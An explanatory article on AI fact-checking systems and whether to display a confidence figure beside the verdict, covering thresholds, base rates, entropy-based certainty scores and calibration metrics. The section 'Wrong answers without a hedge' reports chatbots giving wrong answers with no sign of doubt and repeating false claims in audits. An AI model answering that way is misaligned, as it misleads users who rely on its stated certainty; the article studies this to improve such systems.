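# Showing an AI Fact-Checker's Confidence Alongside Its Verdict

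## What an AI fact-checking system reports

An AI fact-checking system is software that takes a factual claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict, such as "true", "false" or "half true". Computer scientists formalised the task in 2014, largely for journalists and content moderators. General-purpose chatbots now do the same job in public. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

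Some systems also report how likely their verdict is to be right, which is called the system confidence. Readers can easily mistake it for something else, such as how true the claim is or how much evidence the system found.

### From claim to verdict

Professional fact-checkers choose a claim, search for evidence, assign a verdict and write up the result (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, *Show Me the Work*, 2025). Automated systems follow much the same order. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists their stages as detecting claims worth checking, matching them against claims already checked, retrieving evidence, predicting the verdict and producing a justification. Many research systems only retrieve evidence and predict a verdict, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant pattern.

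Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" to explain their own system. Settling the claim takes three facts, each from a different passage: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

The system uses the claim as a search query. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, while a second search compares numerical representations of meaning. The system merges the two rankings, keeps up to 40 candidates, rescores them and passes at most eight to a language model that judges the claim. The search may miss the passage about Alder, because the only content word it shares with the claim is the name of the country. Some versions therefore let the model generate a follow-up question (which country is Alder in?) and search again.

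The judge compares the claim with the passages and fills in several fields. The verdict can be "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". For each passage, the judge records whether it supports or refutes the claim, and with what confidence. It also estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers, and writes a justification. Program code then checks whether the fields are consistent. For instance, if the verdict is "supported" but the judge marked no passage as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". The Acme claim should come out as "supported" with all three passages and as "not enough information" without the one about Alder, although the founder's birthplace is the same in both cases.

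A system built for the public may show much less of this. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool with a chat-style window. The user types in a claim and receives a reliability score, an explanation and a list of sources with their credibility. The score runs from 0% (completely unreliable or false) to 100% (completely reliable or true), and the tool recommends sharing a claim only if it scores above 60%. A score of 50% is harder to interpret than one at either end, because it could mean that the claim is half right, that the system could not reach a verdict, or that it found almost no evidence.

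### Truth, confidence and evidence

A credibility rating, which is a verdict on a graded scale, describes how true a claim is, not how sure the fact-checker is. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses a six-step scale on which "Half True" means that a statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a widely used collection of 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, gives the example "Alice has never lost an election", said of someone who has only ever run unopposed. A system with the full election records could be almost certain that this claim is technically true but misleading, so it could coherently report "Half True" with 95% confidence.

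A system can also return "false" on weak evidence. Usmanova and colleagues describe a system that checked the claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic Covid-19 by 90%. It retrieved a web snippet that gave 70%, but for a different arm of the trial, and answered "refuted" when the correct label was "supported". "False" may have been the better guess from that snippet alone, but a low confidence figure would have shown readers that it was a guess.

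Sufficiency of evidence is a separate matter. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that "not enough information" describes a claim together with a particular set of evidence, never the claim alone. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) adds that sufficiency also depends on the model, since passages that are enough for one model to answer correctly may not be enough for another.

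"Not enough evidence" can also be a confident finding. The AVeriTeC guidelines discuss the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. A search finds no earlier curfew, but one might well have happened without being recorded online. Another claim is that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. The annotator finds no announcement, but also learns that the official channels do not publish in English. In both cases one can be quite sure that the available evidence does not settle the question. An empty search counts more strongly against a claim if evidence would have been easy to find had the claim been true. The guidelines therefore allow "refuted" for "Shakira is Canadian", because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would have surfaced.

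The reverse combination, high confidence on insufficient evidence, is more dangerous. Qiu and colleagues trained a small model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder instead of a passage. They then tested it on 54 cases with passages that were on topic but did not settle the claim. It labelled none of them correctly, and on average gave the correct label a probability of 1.3%. The training was deliberately lopsided, so the size of the failure is weak evidence about deployed systems. Still, *Veri-R1* (2025), a study with more ordinary training, found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy for "support" and "refute", but not consistently for "not enough info". A confidence figure may therefore deserve less trust beside that label than beside the other two.

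People who label data by hand have found it useful to record doubt separately from the label. The labelling guide for *VeriTrail* (2025), a project on the related task of finding unsupported statements in AI-written text, has annotators pick a label and mark "Uncertain" in a separate field. They may choose "conflicting evidence" only when support and refutation seem about equally likely, not because they are unsure. An interface can also show the verdict and the confidence separately. Lease's *Designing Assistive AI Technologies to Support Human Judging of Information Reliability* describes a prototype that shows each article's estimated reputation and stance beside the overall prediction and its confidence. Users can correct the estimates with sliders and watch the result change.

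### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the claim itself. "Unemployment is rising" doesn't specify a place or period, and "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" is true or false depending on when someone said it. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) argued that such ambiguity complicates every stage of fact-checking, because a vague claim leads to a vague query and poor search results. Ambiguity can remain even when the evidence is good. In one of Usmanova and colleagues' examples, the claim says that a protein "regulates" inflammation while the research abstract says "modulates", and it is debatable whether the two words mean the same thing.

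Missing or irrelevant evidence can do more damage. Usmanova and colleagues tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 87% correctly with evidence collected by human annotators, 81% with no evidence, and 38% with passages from a keyword search. The 81% probably overstates how well the model does without evidence, since the claims date from 2021 or earlier and may have been in its training data. The keyword search was also crude. Still, changing only the passages lowered accuracy from 87% to 38%.

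Sources can also disagree, sometimes legitimately, when they interpret an event differently. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) treats conflict and agreement between passages as a cause of the model's uncertainty, which a number alone doesn't show. How much a conflict should matter depends on which sources disagree. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), professional fact-checkers stress the need to assess the reliability of sources as well as to reconcile them. The Veracity tool reports the average credibility of its sources, which can be high even when the decisive passage comes from the least credible one.

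The model itself can also make errors, even when the evidence is complete. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that says the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but it put "supported" in the verdict field. The checking code found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

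When the evidence was easy to find, the system gave "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. The judge had the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33, the judge itself gave no definite verdict, and in the other 18 the checking rules overturned a definite one. When the researchers resent 293 requests to the judge unchanged, 20 verdicts changed. Inspecting the sources would not reveal any of this uncertainty. The judge was a small model, with 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

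The labels used to judge whether a verdict is correct are uncertain. When a second group of annotators redid 100 AVeriTeC claims, their agreement with the first was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts from X, and Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59.3%). For claims like these, "80% sure of being right" is a prediction about a label on which competent people disagree.

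### Who reads the output

Professional fact-checkers have to decide whether a verdict is fit to publish under their own name or needs more investigation, so they treat it as a lead to follow up. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers on five continents and found that they wanted to follow the system's reasoning, see the specific evidence and know where information was missing.

Someone scrolling through X has less time and usually less to go on when deciding whether to believe a post, and perhaps whether to share it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests such as "@grok is this true?" from January and February 2026. Grok's verdict was "true" for 40% of the posts it answered on, "false" for 38% and mixed for 20%, and it declined to judge the remaining 2%. Only 30% of its answers named or linked a source. The mixed answers were hard to classify. Two coders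 who classified 100 replies agreed on 99% of those that both took as plainly true or false, and nearly all their disagreements were over whether an answer counted as mixed.

People who ask a chatbot a question in private must decide whether to accept the answer or check it elsewhere. According to the University of Oxford, the Reuters Institute's annual news survey found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10% worldwide. The Decoder reports from the same survey that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, a figure that is low partly because most respondents do not get news from chatbots. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbot users, several participants described a confidence indicator as a cue for when to do their own checking, although they disagreed about what a percentage measured.

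The usefulness of a confidence figure depends first on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. When a calibrated system gives verdicts at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Researchers score calibration separately from accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help readers tell which verdicts to doubt.

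Reliance is what the reader does with the verdict. Overreliance is acting on a wrong verdict, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance or a sensible level of reader's confidence, which is how sure people are of their own final judgement. Extra information can even increase overreliance. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which two kinds of explanation did not change lay readers' beliefs about news stories but made them more likely to follow the system when it was wrong.

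Discernment is the difference between how much a person believes true claims and how much they believe false ones. Suppose a reader rates the believability of true claims at an average of 70 out of 100 and false claims at 40, and after using a fact-checker the averages fall to 60 and 30. The reader believes false claims less but is no better at telling them from true ones, because the difference is still 30 points. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons lowered belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible.

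## What a verdict without a confidence level leaves out

A system that reports only "false" doesn't show how close it came to another answer. It loses that information when it turns a probability into a label.

### The threshold

An AI fact-checker might compute the probability that a claim is false, then label the claim "false" if that probability is above a threshold, say 50%, and "true" otherwise. Claims scored at 51% and 99% therefore get the same label. If the scores are calibrated, that label is wrong for 49 in 100 claims scored at 51%, compared with 1 in 100 scored at 99%. Claims scored at 49% and 51% get opposite labels, even though their scores are nearly the same.

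Having more possible verdicts makes the problem worse, because a system with four usually picks the most probable one, which may be barely more than 25% likely.

The right threshold for labelling a claim false depends on which mistake does more harm, so it need not be 50%. Let A be the harm of calling a true claim false, and B the harm of calling a false claim true. If a claim is false with probability p, the label "false" has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and the label "true" has an expected harm of p × B. "False" is therefore the better label whenever p is greater than A / (A + B). A platform that considers wrongful flags four times as bad as missed falsehoods should set its threshold at 80%. One that considers missed falsehoods four times as bad, perhaps because it worries about dangerous health rumours, should set it at 20%. If a claim has a 60% chance of being false, the first platform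 would label it "true" and the second would label it "false", even though both read the evidence the same way.

Readers also differ in how much certainty they need. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine needs more than someone settling a bet. Showing the probability would let each of them apply their own threshold instead of relying on the one the designer chose for the label.

### One accuracy figure for every claim

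Publishing the system's overall accuracy does not make up for the missing confidence level. Suppose a system checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones.

| | Labelled "false" | Labelled "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The system judges 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, so its advertised 90% accuracy is accurate. But half of its "false" labels are wrong, because it applies that label to 90 of the 900 true claims and 90 of the 100 false ones. Only about 1% of its "true" labels are wrong.

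How often a "false" label is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are false to begin with. For a system with accuracy a on both true and false claims and a base rate b, the share of "false" labels that are correct is ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). At 90% accuracy, 90% of "false" labels are correct when half the claims are false, but about 8% are correct when one claim in a hundred is false. People who ask a chatbot about a post probably pick doubtful ones, so the base rate there may be fairly high. It is likely to be much lower for software that scans every post on a platform.

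The accuracy figure also doesn't show which 90 of the 180 flagged claims are true, but confidence figures could help. Suppose the system uses a low threshold to miss few false claims, and its calibrated probability of falsehood is 90% for 80 of the flagged claims and 18% for the other 100. About 72 of the 80 are then false, but only about 18 of the 100. A reader who saw these probabilities could accept the first 80 flags and check the other 100 flags before believing them.

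Accuracy also varies with the question. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting. The best systems answered over 90% correctly, but accuracy across all six was 79% on questions in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. Models that scored 88–96% on well-formed questions dropped to between 19% and 70% when the question contained a subtle false premise. The study tested news questions rather than claims to be checked, but people who ask about a rumour often build it into the question. More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or found nothing relevant, and a reader who knows only that a chatbot is "90% accurate" cannot tell whether it found the right article this time.

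Some verdicts are also less reliable than others. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested their fact-checking system of the same name on the AVeriTeC claims. They measured its F1 score for each label, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the label's cases the system finds with how often it is right when it uses the label. Althea scored 0.80 for "refuted" and 0.68 for "supported", but 0.23 for claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The three systems they compared it with scored even lower in that last category.

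### How verdicts move readers

Wrong labels can mislead readers. *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (Tafur and Sarkar, 2023) tested 40 participants, who each judged 40 short news articles, half of them fake. Twenty of the articles carried a label from a simulated detector, which was wrong on six. The labels raised participants' overall accuracy from 60.5% to 68%, but participants agreed with the detector 57.8% of the time when it was wrong. They did worst on real articles labelled fake, recognising only 34.2% of them as real, compared with 58% of real articles that had no label.

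The even mix of real and fake articles favoured the detector. If only a tenth of the articles had been fake, and people had still reacted to each kind of label as they did, the gain would have shrunk from 7.5 percentage points to just under 4.

Labels from a real AI system also influence people across political lines. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines, and how likely they were to share them, from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no credibility signal, media-bias labels from the news service Ground News, the same labels inverted, or an assessment by ChatGPT. ChatGPT called headlines "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate", and participants' accuracy ratings fell in that order. Part of this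 pattern may come from the headlines, since ChatGPT probably gave better labels to more plausible ones.

The comparison between groups avoids that problem. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings the most, with ChatGPT's assessments close behind. A higher average does not necessarily mean that participants got better at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants discounted the Ground News labels on headlines that went against their politics, but ChatGPT's assessments raised ratings whichever side a headline favoured. An AI verdict that influences people on both sides can also mislead both when it is wrong.

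*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared AI warnings with warnings from other sources. The 2,049 participants, all American users of Facebook or Twitter (now X), each saw eight posts, four of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried a warning from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform, or no warning. On a trust scale from −1 to 1, AI warnings lowered trust in false posts by 0.16, fact-checkers' warnings by 0.13, other users' by 0.12 and the platform's by 0.11. AI's small lead was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

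AI warnings had a clearer lead over fact-checkers' warnings among people with little trust in news organisations, on whom they had more than twice the effect (0.47 against 0.21 standard deviations). These readers may also be the least inclined to check an AI verdict against a newspaper. Since Horne put warnings only on false posts, the experiment measured the benefit of correct warnings but not the harm of wrong ones.

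If using a fact-checker taught people to judge claims better themselves, they might notice when its verdict is doubtful. Churina and colleagues tested for this learning in an experiment with 961 Americans. One group saw Althea's verdict on each claim with supporting sources, another explored the evidence with Althea's guidance, a third searched on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, participants judged new claims without help.

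| Group | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both groups that used Althea did best at first, but on new claims they were no better than people who had read unrelated news. The verdict group's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 57.5% even on claims its members had already checked. The strong result for people who searched on their own is less certain because the researchers recruited that group separately and only 46% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67–75% in the other groups. Those other three groups were randomly assigned, and among them a single session with the system produced no lasting improvement in skill. Readers like these would need to see any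 warning about a doubtful verdict alongside the verdict itself.

None of these four experiments compared a verdict alone with the same verdict plus a confidence figure. They show that verdicts influence people, but not that displaying confidence would limit the damage from wrong ones.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

Chatbots usually answer in prose, so they can express doubt with phrases such as "it appears" or "I couldn't find the article" instead of a percentage. Auditors have found that chatbots seldom do so when they are wrong.

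In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published a test of how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses, so at least 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) came with no sign of doubt. Fortune (2025) noted that ChatGPT never declined to answer, whereas Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Finding an article is a different task from judging a claim, but a fact-checker that cites sources has to do both.

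An audit of health answers had a similar result. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each, some worded to steer them towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. BMJ Future Health (2026) reported that half of the 250 answers were problematic and 20% were highly problematic. The chatbots answered with consistent certainty and few caveats, and refused to answer only twice.

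Chatbots also became less likely to withhold an answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers tests of ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. They repeated the false information 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Some of the increase comes from answering more often. If both percentages refer to all prompts, the rate among answers actually given rose from about 26% to 35%. In January 2026, the 11 chatbots tested for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) repeated false information more than 28% of the time.

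Companies have since replaced many of the models in the 2025 audits. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and more detailed count, from tests of five models that anyone can download. The models answered 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", with a range of 60.8% to 82.5% across models. Some of these unhedged answers included milder qualifiers such as "likely", and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

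Hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40.2% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the wording scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones. Removing the key detail made answers less accurate but did not make the wrong ones significantly more likely to contain a hedge.

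Readers who see only the first line of an answer can miss any doubt expressed later in it. Churina and colleagues tested several widely used tools on ten claims. Perplexity judged a viral hoax to be true, while ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode correctly refuted it. In another answer, Perplexity reached the right verdict but opened by calling the claim "mostly true". Two of the ten claims were partly true and partly false, but every tool, including Althea, rated both simply true or false.

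Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored them partly on whether they communicated uncertainty. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes mixed results on 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A confidence percentage alone would not have fixed those answers, because readers needed to know where each rule applied.

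Chatbots may also handle false narratives better than search engines do. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a chatbot failed if it did not challenge a false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. By these criteria, the chatbots failed less often.

### The case for a bare verdict

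A one-word verdict is quick to read, which matters to someone scrolling through a feed. In interviews about an early version of Althea, one participant complained that the full workflow took much longer than using Google, and the redesign did not solve that problem. A confidence figure takes far less time than going through the evidence, but readers still have to interpret it.

A confidence level also gives readers one more thing to remember. Shortly after seeing the posts, Horne's participants correctly recalled only about 60% of the headlines that had carried warnings. People who forget which posts had a warning are unlikely to remember whether the system was 70% or 90% sure.

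Firm wording can be more effective when the verdict is right. Tafur and Sarkar cite an experiment in which the tag "Rated False" reduced belief in fake news more than the tag "Disputed". Softening every verdict would lose some of that benefit on claims that are false. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often the firm verdict is wrong, which in turn depends on the base rate.

Ambiguous wording also leaves room for partisanship. Hoq and colleagues found that when ChatGPT called a headline "somewhat accurate", participants were nearly twice as likely to share it when it matched their politics as when it opposed them. This evidence is indirect, because "somewhat accurate" is a credibility rating, not a statement of doubt. But a partisan could easily read "false, 60% sure" as "possibly true".

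A more serious objection is that the system may express doubt about the wrong verdicts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) examined how five commercial language models express uncertainty, and found gaps of up to 44% between expressed confidence and accuracy. In some cases, the models' confident and hesitant wording matched correctness perfectly, but in others, hesitant answers were more likely to be right than confident ones. Readers who relied on the hedges in those latter cases would do worse than readers who saw none.

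*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how much it matters which statements an AI hedges, in a task other than fact-checking. When the researchers hedged every wrong statement and no correct ones, people's acceptance of the errors fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the hedges instead depended on the AI's own uncertainty, the AI hedged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones, and the hedges had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. Acceptance of the unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%, though that change could easily be chance. Omitting the confidence level is therefore easiest to defend when the system cannot tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

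## How the confidence figure is computed and tested

Whether a confidence figure separates a system's mistakes from its correct answers depends partly on how designers compute it. The five main methods can give very different figures for the same verdict, and some of those figures are not probabilities, even when shown as percentages.

### The probability of the label

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before choosing a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. A designer can ask the model for a one-word verdict, read the logits of the possible labels and convert them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

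P(label i) = exp(logit i) / Σ exp(logit j)

The sum runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. If "true", "false" and "not enough evidence" have logits of 1, 3 and 0, their probabilities are about 11%, 84% and 4%. The system would answer "false" with 84% confidence.

A model can express one verdict with several tokens, such as "False" and "false". Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, therefore add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean true and of all that mean false. Their score is the difference between the two totals, so totals of 20% and 75% give 0.55. However, if the two most probable tokens express the same verdict, they set the score to 1. This can exaggerate the model's certainty. For example, if the model gives "False" 40%, "false" 25%, "True" 20% and "true" 15%, the score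 is 1 even though the opposite verdict has a probability of 35%.

Label probabilities are often unavailable for closed models. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), training a model on human preferences, a standard step in making a chatbot, may also make its probabilities less well calibrated. If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then, so the label may get a probability close to 100% even if the reasoning is wrong.

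A related method uses the probability of the claim's own words. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compare how likely the model is to produce a claim in a context that presents it as factual and in one that presents it as non-factual. A rare name makes the claim less likely in both contexts, so its effect should largely cancel out. They show mathematically that calibration depends on the difference between the errors in the two likelihoods, so errors common to both don't affect it.

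### Entropy and the "31% certainty" puzzle

The probability of the chosen label doesn't show how the model divides the rest among the other labels. Entropy takes all of them into account:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log k, when k labels are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0.97 for probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and 1.37 for 60%, 20% and 20%. The top label has 60% in both cases, but entropy is higher in the second because the remaining 40% is split between two labels.

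Entropy rises with uncertainty, so a designer who wants to display "certainty" has to invert the scale. The inverted score can look like a probability without being one. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on explanations, used the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The system's verdict was "False", with a certainty of 31%, and the instructions told participants that this score indicated how confident the system was that its verdict was correct.

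The 31% can't be the probability of "false" if the system chooses the most probable label. The main text describes only two labels, "true" and "false", so "true" would have had a probability of 69% and the system should have chosen it. An appendix shows a third label, for not enough information, but the most probable of three labels must have a probability of at least 33.3%, so 31% is still too low. Another claim in the experiment had a certainty of 29%.

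The appendix defines the system's uncertainty as the entropy over the three labels, but gives no formula for turning it into a percentage. One plausible conversion, though only a guess, divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

certainty = 1 − H / log k

If there were only two labels, a certainty of 31% would correspond to a probability of about 81.5% for "false". The two scales differ widely over most of their range:

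| Probability of the more likely of two labels | Certainty under this formula |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 71% |
| 99% | 92% |

With three labels, the certainty score no longer determines the probability of the verdict. A score of 31% can occur when the probability of "false" is anywhere from about 49% to 74%. If it is 74%, the other two labels have about 13% each. If it is 49%, one other label is almost as probable.

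Under either version, a participant who took 31% as the chance that the verdict was right would have underestimated the model's confidence. The verdict on the windmill claim was correct. The same problem could affect other displays based on entropy. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* computes uncertainty the same way and also told raters that the number represented confidence in the verdict. Displaying the probability of the chosen label would avoid the confusion, although that probability would still need testing.

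### Asking the model how sure it is

A simpler method is to ask the model to write a confidence figure next to its verdict, for example from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to logits. The system usually displays the number unchanged. In a variant known as P(True), the model answers first, and the system then asks it in a second request for the probability that the answer is correct.

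The wording of the request affects the confidence figure. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked how likely it was to be correct in different but equivalent ways, such as asking for the chance that it was wrong and subtracting that from 100%. The figure changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a system had shown only answers with at least 80% confidence, the change in wording would have changed whether it showed 4–9% of the answers.

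Stated confidence also tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (July 2026), five leading models with web search each judged 997 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026), which deals with choosing claims to check, calls this clustering saturation and notes that it makes the scores uninformative.

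Models are also suggestible on unfamiliar topics, where they may rate almost any claim as likely. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes having the model generate rival claims and adjusting its confidence in the original claim based on its confidence in the rivals. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to the claim that a certain player won an obscure tournament, and also 80% to the same claim about each of three other players. At most one of them can have won, so each figure is divided by the total of 320%. This gives 25%, which better reflects the model's knowledge.

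### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. The system can ask several more times and use the share of new answers that match the original as its confidence. With three extra answers, as in the trivia experiment, the score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. More answers give a finer scale but require more computation. When the answers are full sentences, the system can group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, a method called semantic entropy.

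Repeating a request can reveal unstable verdicts, like those that changed when Pavlíček and colleagues sent identical requests again, but not errors that the model makes every time. In the trivia experiment, DeepSeek repeated its mistake in all three extra answers for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight.

Agreement worked better at finding errors in the chemistry study reported in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026). When models gave a wrong formula for a rare compound, their repeated answers usually differed, and low agreement flagged 86% of these errors. The models were probably guessing, whereas in the trivia experiment they may have learned some of the wrong answers. A false claim that circulated widely before a model was trained could also lead it to repeat the same wrong answer.

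Low agreement can also raise false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5's figures for formation energy, a property of materials, varied so much between answers that the method flagged 94% of the correct ones. A fact-checker might have similar trouble with claims about quantities if it counts slightly different numbers as disagreement.

Wang and colleagues test the stability of the model's reasons instead of its verdict. The model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. A second model estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and the consistency score is 1 minus the average contradiction. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer should name Canberra under both assumptions and score highly. But a model that has firmly learned a wrong answer could score just as highly.

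They therefore combine this score with the one based on label probabilities. The combination is harmonic, so a low value on either score pulls the result down sharply. For instance, the ordinary harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.45, while their average is 0.6.

### Checking the parts of a claim

A system can split a text into smaller claims, check each against an outside source and report the share that pass as its confidence figure. The other methods all rely on the model's own output. Polat and colleagues used chemical databases as the outside source, and their score was closer to the actual rate of correct answers than the model's stated confidence was.

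In fact-checking, the share of facts that pass can differ greatly from the probability that the whole claim is true. For example, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France depends on three facts. If two pass and the third is false, the score is 67%, but the claim is false. A claim based on a single fact can only score 0% or 100%.

The score also depends on which parts the system checks. In one test by Polat and colleagues, 203 of 205 audited flags concerned details with no bearing on the final answer. The outside source may also report a slightly different quantity from the one in the claim. Polat and colleagues' checker flagged 116 values for the band gap, an electronic property of materials, and 107 were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database contained theoretical calculations, which tend to be lower. A fact-checker could make the same mistake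 by comparing a claim about unemployment with a figure based on a different official definition.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a system's confidence figures are from the actual rate of correct verdicts. Testers take verdicts whose correctness they know and group them by confidence. For each group, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

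ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a system has given 200 verdicts at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is (40 × 5 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 11.5 percentage points, which researchers often write as 0.115. A perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of 0. This system is overconfident at every level, most of all when its confidence figure is close to 100%.

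Researchers also report the AUROC, because a low ECE doesn't show that the confidence figure helps readers tell which verdicts to doubt. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The system in the table scores about 0.62, so its confidence figures are only a weak guide to which verdicts are wrong.

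The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong verdict therefore adds 0.36 to the sum being averaged at 60% confidence and about 0.90 at 95%.

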